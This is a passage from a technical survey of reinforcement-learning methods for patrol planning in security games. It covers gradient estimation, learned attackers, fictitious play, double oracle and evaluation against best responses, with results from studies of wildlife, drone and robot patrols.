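The average is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the exact slope. But no single patrol gives an estimate near 0.2, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope takes about 17,400 patrols. The first-visit recursion computes all nine capture probabilities with 54 multiplications.

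A common remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from r(w). This leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged because ∇log p(w) averages zero over routes drawn from p. With the capture probability, 0.52, as the baseline, about 6,800 patrols are enough. A batch of 100 would still give a slope with the wrong sign about one time in nine.

The number of patrols needed does not grow directly with the number of states, which is the method's main advantage on large problems. It does grow with the attack duration, because each extra move adds a random term to ∇log p. Rare captures are also a problem. If a patrol stops one attack in a million, most batches contain no capture and so don't show which changes would help.

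### The attacker's reply

The defender wants to raise the protection, which is the smallest capture probability over all attacks. Where a single attack is the worst for the defender, it stays the worst after a small enough change in θ, so the gradient of the protection is the gradient of J at that attack, the attacker's best response. Every update therefore needs the best response to the current patrol. The program can find it by looking for the worst entry in an exact table, but with a simulator it usually has to train a second learner to play the attacker.

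A learned attacker can never do better than the best response. The capture probability measured against it equals the patrol's true protection plus the learned attacker's shortfall, so any shortfall makes the patrol look better than it is.

Suppose that the attacker in the example has learned to strike the vertices where the defender is not, but has never learned to strike the one it is just leaving. At s = 0.2 the slope against this attacker is −0.6, whereas the slope at the best response is 0.2. The defender therefore lowers s when it should raise it:

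| s | Capture probability against the learned attacker | True protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The patrol scores better against the simulated attacker at every step, while it gets worse against an attacker who watches and best responds. More simulation against the same attacker would not reveal the problem, because those measurements are correct.

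If the program can list the defender's states and start the simulator from any of them, it can estimate every capture probability and take the lowest, so it does not need a learned attacker. With 50 states and 20 targets, about 2,100 simulated patrols from each state bring all 1,000 estimates within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be below the true minimum. For the uniform patrol, where all nine capture probabilities are 5/9, the lowest of nine estimates from 100 patrols each is typically about 0.48. Simulating the chosen attack again with fresh patrols removes this downward bias.

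### When both players learn

The simplest way to train against an adapting attacker is to train both players together. Suppose a guard stands at one of two equal targets, at the first with probability p, and the attacker strikes the first with probability q. The guard's best strategy is p = 1/2. If both players follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1 and update at the same time, the pair (p, q) circles the point (1/2, 1/2), and its distance from that point grows by 2% at every step. If they take turns updating, the pair keeps circling at about the same distance. In both cases the guard's current strategy is sometimes much worse than p = 1/2, and more training does not help.

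*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes such cycles as the general behaviour of simple self-play when players lack information about each other. Researchers have mostly responded with two older game-theory methods, fictitious play and double oracle.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge to an equilibrium. To play its average, a defender draws one of its past strategies at random at the start and follows it to the end. This suits a patrol of limited length, but in an endless patrol an attacker who sees the defender could wait until it recognised the strategy and then respond to that one alone.

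Kamra, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games Using Neural Networks*, combined fictitious play with policy gradients in a program called OptGradFP. Their example is a circular forest where guards hide at chosen points and illegal loggers walk in towards the centre, so the defender sets ambushes and does not patrol. In each round the program

1. draws actions from both players' current strategies and adds them to a memory of all past play,
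2. picks a batch of past games from the memory, keeps the loggers' old actions, and replaces the guards' actions with new ones from their current strategy,
3. takes one policy-gradient step for the guards, and then does the same for the loggers.

The memory holds actions from the whole history, so each player trains against roughly the average of its past opponents. The program computes only a step towards a best response, never a full one. It found good strategies where two earlier methods failed to converge. According to the slides *Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games* (2018), training on 1,000 forests took seven days, and the trained network then produced a strategy for a new forest in 90 milliseconds.

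OptGradFP draws each guard's distance and angle from a family of distributions with only two parameters, so a guard cannot, for instance, choose evenly between three thickets in different directions. Kamra and co-authors later identified the fixed shape of these distributions as the program's weakness. Their next program, described in *DeepFP for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Action Spaces*, uses networks that can produce a much wider range of distributions. It can also use an exact best response where one is available.

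Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, gives each player two neural networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns the player's average strategy by imitating everything the first has done. *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2021) applies the method to security games on networks.

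Mareddy used it in the 2026 study of drones with hidden battery levels. The drone guards four targets on a 5 × 5 grid, far from its base, and attacks take three steps. An alarm immediately identifies the target under attack, which makes the drone's task easier than in most patrolling games. Mareddy first trained both players with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Each player treated the other as part of the environment. Over five runs, the drone stopped an average of 25% of attacks in the first half of training and 9% in the second.

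This collapse may be partly due to the attacker learning to play well. Mareddy found that a good hand-written patrol with the same 12-unit battery stopped no attacks against a worst-case attacker. If so, the early figure of 0.25 would be the misleading one.

With a battery of 20 units, the average strategy from neural fictitious self-play settled at 0.87 in one run, while a second run was noisier. The hand-written patrol with the same battery stopped only 0.25 of attacks by a worst-case attacker, and no more than 0.71 with any battery. Either the drone had learned a far better patrol or the attacker it trained against was weak. Mareddy planned to find out which by training a new attacker against the finished patrol. That test and the full set of five runs are not yet complete, so Mareddy calls the result strong but preliminary evidence. The study therefore supports the warning about simultaneous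 learning but does not yet show that fictitious play solves the problem.

### Double oracle with learned replies

Double oracle starts with a short list of strategies for each player and adds best responses to it. The result is exact only if those responses are exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses learned responses to plan wildlife patrols. A ranger and a poacher move over a grid, the poacher sets snares, and each player sees the other's footprints only in its own cell.

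DeDOL, the program by Wang and colleagues, trains a Q-learning network for every new response. It changes the basic method in three ways. It starts the lists with sensible hand-written strategies instead of untrained networks. It trains each response against a mixture that includes some random choices from the opponent's list, so that the response does not depend too closely on one opponent. It also solves a separate game for each place where the poacher might enter, then merges the lists.

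The table gives the ranger's expected payoff on maps with randomly drawn animal densities. The last method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly traverses the whole game tree.

| Grid | Steps in a game | Hand-written patrol | Basic learned double oracle | Best version of DeDOL | Regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | −1.91 | −8.98 | −0.25 | too large |
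| 7 × 7 | 75 | −4.06 | −10.65 | −0.54 | too large |

Wang and colleagues could compute the poacher's exact best response only on the smallest grid, where DeDOL did worse than the method that searches the whole tree. A 5 × 5 grid has more than 10²⁰ situations that a player can tell apart, so on the larger grids they scored each patrol against a learned poacher, which they trained for longer than the ones inside the program. Those payoffs are therefore upper limits on what the ranger can guarantee. Each figure is also the best over several rounds, which favours rounds in which the poacher happened to train badly. DeDOL completed only about four or five rounds in three to five days, and Wang and colleagues say that coming close to equilibrium would take more rounds.

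They also tried a policy-gradient method for the ranger's response but dropped it because it did not converge. They explain that it learned an average of all possible sweeping routes. Averaging a clockwise and an anticlockwise patrol causes the same problem.

Later work on wildlife patrols has moved in two directions. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2022) presents a method that is simpler and faster to train than DeDOL and produces strategies people can inspect before relying on them. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses double oracle to plan against errors in a poaching forecast learned by a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. The paper warns against methods that return a single fixed patrol, since poachers can learn to anticipate it.

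Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, worked out what imperfect responses cost. In their games one player picks from a finite list, such as all routes below a certain length, and the other picks from a continuous range, such as attack probabilities. Suppose the defender's learned responses fall short of the best by at most ε₁ and the attacker's by at most ε₂, and the program stops when neither learned response improves on the current mixtures by more than a tolerance ε in total. The result is then an equilibrium to within

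ε + ε₁ + ε₂.

Li and colleagues tested this on a patrolling game with 20 and 50 sites. They trained the defender's network with REINFORCE and the attacker's with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. After at most 25 rounds on 20 sites, the gap was 0.03, compared with a defender's payoff of about 2.75. They measured this gap using the learned responses, so 0.03 is the ε in the formula, and ε₁ and ε₂ are unknown.

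Against the attacker from their program, on maps that the networks had not seen in training, the defender protected more value than its rivals:

| Defender | 20 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 2.43 | 4.19 |
| Network trained against random disturbances | 2.50 | 4.26 |
| Network trained by double oracle | 2.56 | 4.70 |

The last defender had trained against this attacker, which gives it an advantage. The attacker doesn't watch the patrol, and the payoff counts only the value of attacked sites that the defender visits, so the defender scores the same for a successful attack as for no attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learned route planning than about protection.

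In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), a defender guards flags on a 200-vertex graph against a growing list of attacker strategies. New attackers captured flags in the first and third rounds, and the defence adapted to allow none in the second and fourth. In the sixth round it could no longer adapt fully. An even round with no captures meant only that the defence could stop the attackers already on the list.

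### Simple methods, properly tuned

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether fictitious play and double oracle are worth the computation they require, since every round of either method involves solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem. They compared both methods with PPO and two other policy-gradient methods in plain self-play. All three policy-gradient methods include an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying random, and limit the size of each update.

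The entropy term can stop the circling in the two-target example. When the term has a weight of 0.1 and the pair (p, q) is near (1/2, 1/2), each step moves the pair 2% closer to that point instead of 2% further away. When the targets differ in worth, the term also shifts the resting point slightly away from the optimum. With worths of 2 and 1, the guard learns to protect the richer target with probability 0.69 instead of the optimal 2/3.

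One study trained 7,000 strategies with 350 settings on five games with hidden information, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. It scored every strategy by its exact loss against a best response. The methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation did not beat the tuned policy gradients.

None of the five games is a patrol, but the result weakens the case that patrol planners need the more elaborate methods. It also casts some doubt on the failure of policy gradients in the wildlife study. Wang and colleagues report one set of attempts, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that researchers have often tuned such baselines badly.

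### A planner without an attacker

Yang and colleagues trained the defender without using the attacker's response. They say reinforcement learning is hard to apply directly to their game because the defender has infinitely many strategies, the attacker's best response has no formula, and the defender learns late whether a move was good. A second learner in the attacker's role would also make training less stable.

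Their planner instead learns to produce short tours with some randomness. A network reads the coordinates of the sites and picks the next unvisited site until the tour is complete. REINFORCE trains it to minimise

length of the tour − α × entropy of the choices,

where a larger α makes the tours longer and less predictable. The baseline is the result of always taking the network's most likely choice. Training on random maps of ten sites took about 80 minutes on one graphics card, and Yang and colleagues then used the same network on maps with up to 200 sites.

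The attacker comes in only at the end, when the schedules are evaluated. For each method, eight to ten schedules were generated with different values of α, and the highest expected payoff an attacker could get from each was estimated. Payoffs are scaled so that the attacker gains 1 against a fixed reference tour. When the attacker's reward grows steadily during the attack and the penalty for capture is moderate, the attacker gains about 0.25 against the learned planner and about 4 against the patrol that minimises the mean hitting time.

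The learned planner also did best as the number of sites grew, but that test had no penalty for capture, which favours short tours over unpredictable ones. When the penalty was high and the attacker could see the defender or one site, a random walk that tracks how long each site has gone without a visit did better. Yang and colleagues, who also developed this method, attribute the result to the other schedules' dependence on their own past. A tour visits each site once, so an attacker who remembers the round so far knows which sites the defender will not visit again until the round ends.

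### Learned attackers as a test

A learned attacker is also useful on its own, to test patrols for which nobody can compute the attacker's best response. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* tests four ways of coordinating a team of robots against an attacker that starts with no knowledge and learns while it watches. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over all maps, team sizes, attack durations and time limits.

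| How the robots choose their next site | Attack at random | Learned attacker | Attacker who foresees every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions between robots | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| A formula for the value of each move | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Learning from the other robots' choices | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| At random | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The best attack possible without foresight succeeds at least as often as the learned attacker and no more often than the attacker who foresees every move. The auction system's true average protection against a best response within the time limit is therefore between 14% and 36%. The interval is wide, but testing against only a random attacker would have given an estimate of 58%.

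The random patrol did worst, even though its moves were unpredictable, because it sometimes left large areas unvisited with no robot nearby. The researchers conclude that patrols against intelligent attackers must give some weight to efficient coverage, even if that makes them more predictable.

They also recorded three real robots randomly patrolling an office and ran the attackers on 25 recordings of 20 minutes each. With a 90-second attack, the learned attacker succeeded in 84% of the recordings and the random attacker in 72%. With a 30-second attack, an attacker who strikes as soon as a robot leaves succeeded in all of them and the learned attacker in 92%, a difference of only two recordings.

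### Exact or sampled gradients

There is little reason to simulate patrols for one defender with a modest memory on a known graph. Exact gradients have no noise, and computing them also identifies the worst attack. Programs such as *Regstar* can use the time saved for more random starts, which exact and sampled gradients both need because both end at local optima.

Simulation becomes more attractive when several robots react to one another. Twelve robots on 50 vertices have about 10²² capture probabilities if the attacker sees every robot, which is too many to store, but simulating twelve robots takes about twelve times as much computation as simulating one. Footprints and other traces also favour simulation, because the defender's best move then depends on everything it has seen.

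The exact table is better than simulation when the attacker can wait a long time. A simulation of a few hundred steps will almost never reach a situation that occurs once in a million years, so neither the defender nor a learned attacker is trained to respond to it. This does no harm if no real attacker would wait that long. But the length of the simulation limits how long the modelled attacker can wait, so the modeller should choose that length deliberately.

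The two approaches can also be combined. If a network's next move depends only on the current vertex and a limited memory, a program can run the network once for each state, tabulate the move probabilities and compute the exact protection with the first-visit recursion. The patrol then has the same guarantee as one from an exact method, however noisy its training was. A network that takes its whole history as input can't be tabulated this way, but exact scoring may still be possible if the game is short enough. Rudolph and colleagues' program scores a strategy exactly in under two minutes on an ordinary computer, for games with millions of distinguishable situations.
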